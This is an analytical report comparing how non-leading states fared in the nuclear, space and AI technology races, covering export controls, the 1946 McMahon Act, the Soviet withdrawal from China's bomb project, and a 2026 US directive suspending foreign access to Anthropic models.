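# Options of Non-Leading States in AI Competition and in Earlier Technology Races

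## Which states are non-leading, and what the nuclear, space and AI races consist of

The leading powers in a technology race are the few states that advance the technical frontier. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in nuclear weapons and spaceflight during the Cold War, and the United States and China do so today in artificial intelligence (AI). A non-leading state is any other state that the race affects. This group includes rich allies of the leaders, such as Britain, Japan and West Germany in the Cold War, and poor countries whose only part in a race may be to supply uranium ore, host a tracking station or buy the finished product. All of them have had to decide what to build, what to buy and from whom, and which conditions to accept. Leading powers have often limited those choices.

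A state's position depends on the race and can change. China was a non-leading state when it tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 but is now a leading power in AI. Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and Soviet rockets but has no comparable position in AI.

Non-leading states stand to lose autonomy, the practical ability to make and carry out their own choices, even if they keep their legal sovereignty. A government can have every right to run its hospitals and army as it sees fit and still depend on a foreign supplier for reactor fuel, satellite launches or software. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), heavy reliance on American or Chinese AI systems could leave a country formally sovereign but with little control over the systems that run its industry, defence and health care.

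### Why "middle power" has no agreed definition

Much of the writing on non-leading states concerns "middle powers". Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, finds no consensus definition of the term, no accepted thresholds and no agreed list of members. As Patrick recounts, the Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero placed a middle class of states between the great and the small in the sixteenth century. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the label in the 1940s to seek a recognised role for their countries in the new United Nations.

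Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, sort definitions of a middle power into four types, including the functional, hierarchical and behavioural. Under the functional definition, a middle power is a state that contributes to peace and stability through international institutions, which in practice meant Western states that accepted American leadership. The hierarchical definition ranks states by economic or military weight. Canada and Australia, the standard examples, usually rank between eighth and fifteenth, far from the middle of 195 states, and scholars who use the rankings tend to leave out Russia, Brazil and Iran, which rank close to them. Under the behavioural definition, which Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal proposed in 1993, a middle power works through multilateral bodies and acts as a good international citizen. Higgott (2026) now calls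 that model outdated and says it was overstated from the start. He describes today's middle powers as pragmatic states that hedge between the major powers issue by issue.

The fourth definition includes any state that calls itself a middle power, as Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia did when they formed the MIKTA group in 2013. This would exclude several of the most influential candidates, because India expects to become a great power, Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging", and France and Britain, as Patrick notes, may also resist the label.

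Robertson and Carr examined six self-declared middle powers over two decades and concluded that scholars should retire the concept because it no longer captures anything substantive about how such states behave. This objection is weaker when the term only describes where a state stands in one field, as it does in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). That paper defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy AI. It takes its threshold from a Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. France and Canada are boundary cases because the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train general-purpose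 models, but published estimates put them below the threshold.

This test concerns whether a government can regulate at the point where a developer fixes a model's capabilities. It also includes Kenya and Nigeria, which a test of wealth would exclude and which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. Its weakness is the fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a developer may cross in a few years as computing power gets cheaper and still be far behind the leaders. A looser definition works better for comparing three technologies: a middle power is a non-leading state with enough industry, money or diplomatic weight to influence the outcome, whether or not it calls itself one.

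### The nuclear and space races

| Year | Nuclear race | Space race |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb and drops two on Japan | |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | |
| 1952 | Britain tests its first bomb; the United States tests a thermonuclear device | |
| 1953 | President Eisenhower offers other states help with civilian nuclear technology ("Atoms for Peace") | |
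| 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency begins work | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite |
| 1960–61 | France tests its first bomb (1960) | The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbits the Earth (1961) |
| 1964–65 | China tests its first bomb (1964) | France launches a satellite on its own rocket (1965) |
| 1968–70 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature (1968) and takes effect (1970) | American astronauts land on the Moon (1969); Japan and China launch satellites on their own rockets (1970) |
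| 1975 | | American and Soviet crews dock in orbit |

The hard part of making an atomic bomb is producing the material for it, either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons, and the same machines can do both. Reactors also make plutonium as they burn fuel. Nuclear technology is therefore dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and an outsider cannot easily tell a state that wants electricity from one that wants a bomb. Britain's Calder Hall reactors began to feed the electricity grid in 1956 while they also made plutonium for British weapons.

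The leaders were far ahead. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, when Britain, France and China together had a few hundred. Britain and France wanted their own weapons partly because neither could be certain that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs, and partly to keep their status as great powers. China wanted protection from both leaders. Most other states wanted reactors rather than bombs. Japan had almost no oil, and Indian planners hoped that nuclear power would speed industrialisation.

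In space, the leaders were the first to have large rockets, and these too were dual-use. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a version of its first intercontinental missile. Prestige drove much of the spending, including the roughly $25 billion the United States spent on the Apollo Moon programme. Other governments had more practical aims. France and Japan hoped that rocket programmes would give their engineers skills and their firms orders, and France was also developing missiles for its nuclear force. Communications mattered most to large or scattered countries. Canada acquired a satellite in 1972 to reach its far north, and Indonesia acquired one in 1976 to link its islands. Both bought their satellites from an American company and launched them on American rockets, so they didn't need their own launchers but did depend on a launching state's willingness to carry the satellites.

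### The layers of AI and who controls them

An AI system depends on several layers of industry, called the stack. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. They or others then run the trained model to answer requests. Both steps need processing power, called compute, which requires chips, buildings to house them, and electricity.

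Energy is the layer most open to non-leading states. AI data centres had a power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York state, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Chips accounted for about 11.8 gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment for the rest. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries layer by layer. Its leaders in physical inputs, which cover minerals and energy, include China, Indonesia and South Africa but not the United States.

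Chips are the most concentrated layer. The American company Nvidia designed the chips that supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon designed much of the remainder. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly every leading AI chip. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. European and Japanese firms supply much of the production equipment and materials. The Chinese company Huawei also designs AI chips, but *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in compute.

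Control over data centres depends on who owns them as well as on where they stand. The United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany 529, Britain 523 and China 449, but these counts give a small server hall the same weight as a giant one. A better measure is Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and some 18 per cent in all other countries together. Epoch AI also calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These companies often build abroad, so a country can host a large data centre without controlling what happens inside it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according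 to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

The spending behind these shares is hard for any government to match. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the companies' capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion, based on their own guidance: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Much of this, though not all, goes into AI. Stanford HAI reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. The Chinese figure omits much of the country's state-directed funding, so the comparison overstates the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a state that buys the same amount of compute every year would see its share of new supply fall by about 60 per cent annually.

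Stanford HAI counts models using a list of notable releases that Epoch AI curates by hand. In 2025 the United States produced 50 of them, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. Epoch AI keeps adding earlier models to the list, so a later version, which Brookings cites from South Korea's science ministry, has 59 American, 35 Chinese and 8 South Korean models. A notable model is not necessarily a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and Brookings judges the Korean ones to be below the best American and Chinese systems. The two leaders were much closer in model quality than in resources. In March 2026 the top American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, by Stanford HAI's comparison.

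The leaders' hold is weakest in applications, the products and services built on top of models. Hospitals, factories and ministries everywhere have data and working knowledge that no model developer has. But competition is growing. China accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, and Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea to concentrate on critical systems such as power grids and hospitals, where buyers care more about who controls a supplier than about its price.

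Counting the layers of the AI stack in which a country leads can overstate its strength. Tanner and colleagues class the European Union with the United States and China as a broad leader because some member state leads in every layer except compute hardware, yet the whole of Europe produced two notable models in 2025. Their main conclusion, that almost no country can run the full stack alone, is better supported. Brookings, which published the report, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, all of which profit from cross-border supply. But the supply chain supports the conclusion, since even the United States depends on a Taiwanese foundry and South Korean memory. Governments that speak of "sovereign AI" mostly have a more limited aim than running the full stack. They want to keep control over the AI they depend on by owning some of the models, compute or data, or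 by securing firm terms of access.

### What a state can lose

A state can lose the ability to build a technology, the ability to use it, or its say in the rules, and it may keep one of these without the others. In the nuclear race, building requires an enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor. In the space race it requires a launcher, and in the AI race it requires tens of thousands of advanced chips and the people to run them. Few non-leading states ever had the ability to build, so most of them lose the option of building in the future.

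The ability to use a technology is more widespread and can disappear faster. A power station stops without fuel, and a service that runs on a foreign company's model stops when access ends, as happened in June 2026 when a US directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models. This risk depends largely on how the model is released. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which means that customers send requests to a model on the provider's computers and the provider can cut them off. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run a copy that nobody can recall, although it will become outdated.

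Influence over the rules is harder to measure. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for promises from the few that had them, and states without weapons helped negotiate those terms. In AI, non-leading states have to govern models made by foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the European Union legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

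Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches to AI: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a leader, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by drawing on several suppliers. In the nuclear and space races, non-leading states also ran national programmes and negotiated treaties. Leading powers constrain other states by withholding knowledge and access and by restricting materials, components and computers. They also attach conditions to what they supply and apply pressure through alliances, sanctions and force. Non-leading states respond by building national programmes, building jointly with others, hedging between suppliers or stopping short of a finished capability, controlling something the leaders need, and shaping the international rules.

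## Withholding knowledge and access

In technology denial, a leading power withholds knowledge, materials, equipment or services from another state. Leading powers have done this even to their allies. The United States stopped sharing atomic know-how with Britain in 1946, and the Soviet Union broke off its help for China's bomb in 1959 and 1960. In June 2026 the United States ordered the AI developer Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its two newest models, which also cut off US allies.

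### Britain, 1943 to 1958

In 1941 a committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Washington to start a full programme. The American project soon outgrew the British one, and in early 1943 its managers sharply cut the information they passed to Britain. Churchill protested, and on 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. The two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other and to seek each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling others about it. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefit it would get from the work after the war. In return, British scientists joined the American project, about twenty of them at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

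British scientists did not work at Hanford, where American reactors made plutonium, but those at Los Alamos, including the mathematician William Penney, learned a great deal about weapon design. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the defeat of Japan. The two leaders kept these understandings secret, and hardly anyone in Congress knew of them.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and it took effect on 1 January 1947. It created a class of "restricted data" that covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of material for them. Passing such data abroad to harm the United States became punishable by prison or death. The act made no exception for Britain. News in early 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada,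 which included the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had hardened opinion in Congress. McMahon later told Churchill that he would have written a different law had he known of the Quebec Agreement.

Clement Attlee's government had decided in 1945, before the Act, to set up a research establishment at Harwell and build a reactor that could make plutonium. After the Act, Britain had to finish the work alone. On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Penney led the design work, and he and his colleagues drew on what they remembered from Los Alamos. Plutonium was the bottleneck, and the new reactors at Windscale only began to supply it in 1952. By the time Churchill returned to office in October 1951, the programme had cost about £100 million, most of which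 Parliament did not know about.

Britain replaced the knowledge it lost access to in 1946 and tested its own bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, with a yield of about 25 kilotons (the force of 25,000 tonnes of TNT). But the United States had moved ahead by then, and four weeks later it tested a thermonuclear device about 400 times as powerful.

Some cooperation continued in the meantime. In January 1948 Britain gave up both its say over American use of the bomb and a share of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo in exchange for information in a few limited areas. Talks about a fuller partnership collapsed in early 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. In 1954 Congress allowed allies to receive data on the size, weight and effects of American weapons, but still not on their design.

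The timing makes it doubtful that British tests caused the full restoration. Britain decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, but its first attempts, in May and June 1957, fell well short of the intended yield of one megaton. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met in Washington three weeks later, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test came on 8 November, about two weeks after the promise.

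The promise also had earlier causes. Eisenhower had long thought that the United States had treated Britain unfairly. In March 1957, he and Macmillan had agreed to station American Thor missiles in Britain as the two governments repaired relations after the Suez crisis. The Soviet Union had also tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953, so keeping secrets from Britain protected less than it had in 1946.

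The British tests still mattered because they made Britain eligible to receive American design information. The amendment that Eisenhower signed on 2 July 1958 let the president share this information only with allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own, a condition that only Britain could meet. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Most plausibly, a decade of British work made the exchange worthwhile and legally possible, and Sputnik determined when it happened. France's 1960 test brought no comparable agreement, which supports this reading. Britain went on to build a version of an American warhead and later relied on American missiles, first Skybolt and then Polaris, which came with conditions.

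### China, 1957 to 1964

In January 1955 Mao Zedong decided to seek an atomic bomb, and that year the Soviet Union agreed to supply a research reactor. It went much further in an agreement of 15 October 1957, promising China a prototype bomb, missiles and the technical data to make them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had just survived an attempt by rivals to remove him and wanted Mao's support at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that November. Soviet engineers also helped China plan uranium mines, an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium reactor in Gansu province. In the summer of 1958 Soviet weapons specialists gave Chinese officials a lecture on how a bomb works.

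The Soviet Union never sent China the prototype bomb. In 1958 Mao saw Soviet proposals for a joint submarine fleet and a jointly owned naval radio station as attempts to control China. That August his forces shelled islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which alarmed Moscow. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would not send the prototype or the data for the time being, because this could upset its talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. Chinese officials named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal.

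In July 1960 the Soviet Union recalled all its experts from China, both civilian and military. About 1,390 left within roughly six weeks, many taking their drawings with them. More than 200 of the experts had worked in the nuclear industry. The Soviet Union also cancelled 343 contracts, by China's count.

The Soviet specialists left behind a half-built nuclear industry. China had already received most of the equipment for the Lanzhou enrichment plant, but the plutonium reactor was far from complete, so Chinese planners put enrichment first. As a result, China's first bomb used uranium-235, whereas the first bombs of the other four nuclear powers had used plutonium. Chinese physicists also found that a figure in their notes from the Soviet lecture did not match their own results, and they repeated the calculation nine times before concluding that the figure was wrong.

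Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China tested a bomb of about 22 kilotons on 16 October, seven years and a day after the Soviet promise. A prototype would have saved design work, but the nine months between the first uranium and the test suggest that the supply of material determined the timing. The departure of the engineers who knew the plants therefore probably delayed China more than the refusal of the prototype. Soviet help had also sped up the programme before it ended, since China would have needed longer to build an enrichment plant without it.

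### The directive to Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave only selected companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their own systems. Anthropic later gave access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water suppliers, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in Arab News. Canada's government gained access in early June, according to Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026). Anthropic offered the European Union access at about the same time, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

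On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same model with safeguards that block requests for help with hacking, went to the public. Three days later Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department, the company reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access to it, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, quotes the letter.

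An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software, knowledge or services go to foreigners. Companies normally check a published list to see whether the law covers their product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can also send a company a confidential "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Just Security reports that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

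Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone late on 12 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that businesses with either model built into their software faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

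### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the department's regulations, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's letter cited that risk, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for using a country-specific rule to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

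The harder legal question is whether anything crossed a border. Customers who use a model through an API receive its answers but not its parameters. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the bureau did not already have that power.

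One possible answer for Commerce was that access gives away some of the underlying technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model count as one.

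Commerce never had to defend its reading at length. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the statute's consultation and public notice procedure for emerging technologies. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew it a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to rule.

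### How the restriction ended

The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that its models were only an incremental advance over their rivals. Administration officials complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

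On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated their access with the government.

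As concessions, Anthropic trained a new filter and made two promises to the US government. It says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also rejects more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards. Foreign users regained the service on terms that Anthropic and the US government had agreed.

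OpenAI's next model reached foreign users late, although the government issued no formal order. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners" and said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this. The government approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), which cited Bloomberg. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default, DW reported. The company widened the preview to other countries in early July and opened the model to the public on 9 July.

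The government's role is disputed. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, writes that the government barred OpenAI from a public release. A White House official told Axios, in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), that no permission "is required or granted" and pointed to an executive order of 2 June, which sets up a voluntary review before release and rules out compulsory licensing. That the review is voluntary may matter little to a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product for 18 days.

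### What allied governments said and did

Britain spent the first weekend lobbying for an exemption from the ban. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, treated the loss of access as a defence matter because the best models now help run drones and protect networks.

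Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was more conciliatory. According to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify". Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction but welcomed the American admission that frontier models could be dangerous. He urged Trump to share them and, according to Newsday (2026), promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

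The G7 leaders were meeting in France that week, and some of their delegations talked with Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, but did not settle whether these would be countries or companies. No such scheme had emerged when the restriction ended. Lutnick's first list of exemptions included no allied organisation, and the full restoration applied to every country, whether or not its government had lobbied. There is little sign that allied pressure obtained anything specific, though officials may have weighed it in private.

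Most of the money that governments cited in response predated the directive. Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and the European Commission had already been preparing its plan for homegrown AI. Some of the loudest calls for independence came from companies that stood to gain, such as the Canadian developer Cohere, whose co-founder Aidan Gomez called the order a "massive wake-up call".

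Allied access remained uncertain after July. The British government's AI testing institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release in June, but in September it reportedly did not get to examine Anthropic's next model, according to Kelly in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British think tank RUSI, notes that the executive order of 2 June also gives the US government a preview of the most capable models before any other partner, and that the threshold for which models qualify is classified.

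### The November rule

On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to chips, described in its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule restricts data centres outside China from renting out large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies, among others. It took effect on 19 November and formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a control on exports of model parameters that the Trump administration had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). With that control gone and the Anthropic directive withdrawn, the United States had no general published restriction on foreigners' use of American models at the start of December.

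The legal barrier to a new restriction on model access is lower than it was in June. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale observes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the new rule makes a large exception to that advice. A later administration could argue by analogy that it can also control access to models, although the rule still depends on the physical chips, which the United States clearly has the power to regulate.

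### How the cut-offs compare

| | Britain, 1946 | China, 1959–60 | Foreign users of Anthropic's models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader withheld | Data on weapon design and plutonium production | The promised prototype, advisers, drawings and undelivered equipment | Use of two running models |
| What the other side kept | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb | Trained staff and most of an enrichment plant | Weaker models from the same and other suppliers |
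| Time until it took effect | Five months from signature | About six weeks for the experts to leave | Hours |
| Time to a substitute | Six years to a first bomb | Five years from the refusal, four from the withdrawal | Little delay for routine work; no clear equal to Mythos 5 for finding software flaws |
| Restoration | 1958, after twelve years | None before the test of 1964 | 18 days for Fable 5, longer for some users of Mythos 5 |

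The McMahon Act and the Soviet withdrawal slowed the British and Chinese programmes but did not stop them, because know-how is hard to take back. Penney's team could still use what they had learned at Los Alamos, and Chinese engineers could finish a plant that Soviet advisers had helped them plan. Users of a hosted model lose the model itself when their access ends. A water company that had been using Mythos could keep the repairs it had already made, but it could not use Mythos to look for the next flaw. According to an analysis from the University of Surrey, this was the first time export controls had restricted a live AI service, and access could also end for commercial reasons because some developers depend on very large investments.

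However, an AI service is much easier to replace than a weapons programme, as long as rivals are close behind. A company could move most of its work from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but both are American, and Washington could restrict them with the same kind of letter. Kimi K2.7 was outside Washington's reach, though a state that relied on it would depend on Chinese developers for improvements. A government that wanted its own frontier model would need years to build one, and it would face the problem Britain had in 1952, when the United States moved on to the hydrogen bomb just as Britain got its own atomic bomb.

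Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". When the gap is small, as it seems to have been for most users in June 2026, a cut-off is a nuisance. He expects the United States to have more reason and more ability to restrict its best models if progress speeds up and the gap widens. An 18-day interruption is a poor guide to how allies would fare in that case, especially since Britain had its own weapons programme to offer in 1958, whereas no American ally had a comparable model in 2026.

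## Restricting materials, components and computers

A state with trained engineers still needs special materials, engines and computers, and it usually has to buy some of them abroad. Leading powers can refuse to sell, but this only works if the buyer can't find another seller or get the goods through a third country. Most of the export control system exists to prevent these workarounds.

### Lists, licences and supplier clubs

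Export control lists set technical thresholds, such as a computer's speed or a rocket's range, and an exporter needs a licence to send anything above them to certain destinations. Officials ask who will use the goods and for what, then refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions such as inspections. Many governments also require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows the buyer is making weapons.

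Suppliers coordinate their export control lists so that they don't undercut each other. From 1949 the United States and its allies did this against the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris known as COCOM. Later groups aimed their controls at non-leading states. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had provided its heavy water. The next year seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978. Members export the items on a "trigger list" only if the buyer accepts international inspection of them. In 1992, after inspectors had found that Iraq's secret bomb programme relied heavily on ordinary industrial imports, the group added a list of dual-use goods. It also made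 most nuclear sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities.

The group now has 48 members, which decide by consensus and apply the guidelines through their own laws. Canada, Japan and West Germany were among the founders, so non-leading states have been among the suppliers from the start.

After India tested a nuclear device, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with the country. At the time, one of a pair of twin reactors in Rajasthan was running and the other was half built. The first, which Canadian engineers helped to finish, had taken about eight years. The second took India thirteen years and entered service in 1981. India then built a series of its own reactors to a similar design.

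The United States and its six main trading partners agreed on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It covers technology for rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, according to a State Department briefing kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Five hundred kilograms is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. The regime is voluntary and cannot punish anyone, but in 1990 Congress required sanctions on foreign organisations whose trade broke the MTCR's guidelines.

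### Goods made in another country

American export controls also cover some foreign products that contain American parts or are made with American technology. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product needs a US licence if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations. The foreign direct product rule can cover a product with no American parts if its maker used American software, technology or equipment. Chip factories everywhere use such tools, so the rule covers the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. In December 2024 the Commerce Department widened the rule and added controls on high-bandwidth memory (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Most of this memory comes from South Korea.

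Allies have resisted American technology restrictions in the past. In June 1982 President Reagan barred European firms from using American technology to build turbines for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan dropped the ban in November. European governments had turbine makers of their own to protect. No ally now makes advanced AI chips without American tools.

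American law also affects purchases from China. In May 2025 BIS, the US export control office, warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls, so buying or using them could break US law. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the penalties include prison and fines. In October 2025 China similarly announced that it would require licences for foreign goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths by value. It suspended the measure for a year the following month, after a deal with Washington.

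### India's cryogenic engine

In November 1990 the Indian government approved the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), a rocket for putting communications satellites into high orbits. Its top stage needed a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) explains in *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage* that the technology is difficult because the hydrogen has to stay at −253 °C and the pumps turn at around 40,000 revolutions a minute.

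In January 1991 ISRO ordered two flight-ready stages from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make more. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) gives the price as 2.35 billion rupees, or $120 million, but the Los Angeles Times (1993) put it at $350 million. At the 1991 exchange rate, the rupee price is closer to the lower figure.

The sale clearly broke the MTCR guidelines. Their strictest category includes engines with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) above 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Soviet engine produced 7.5 tonnes of thrust (about 74,000 newtons) for some twelve minutes, which gives about 53 million newton-seconds, roughly 50 times the limit. S. Chandrashekhar, an official in ISRO's launch vehicle office, later said that he had expected sanctions and doubted that the weakened Soviet Union could withstand American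 pressure, but that nobody at ISRO would listen.

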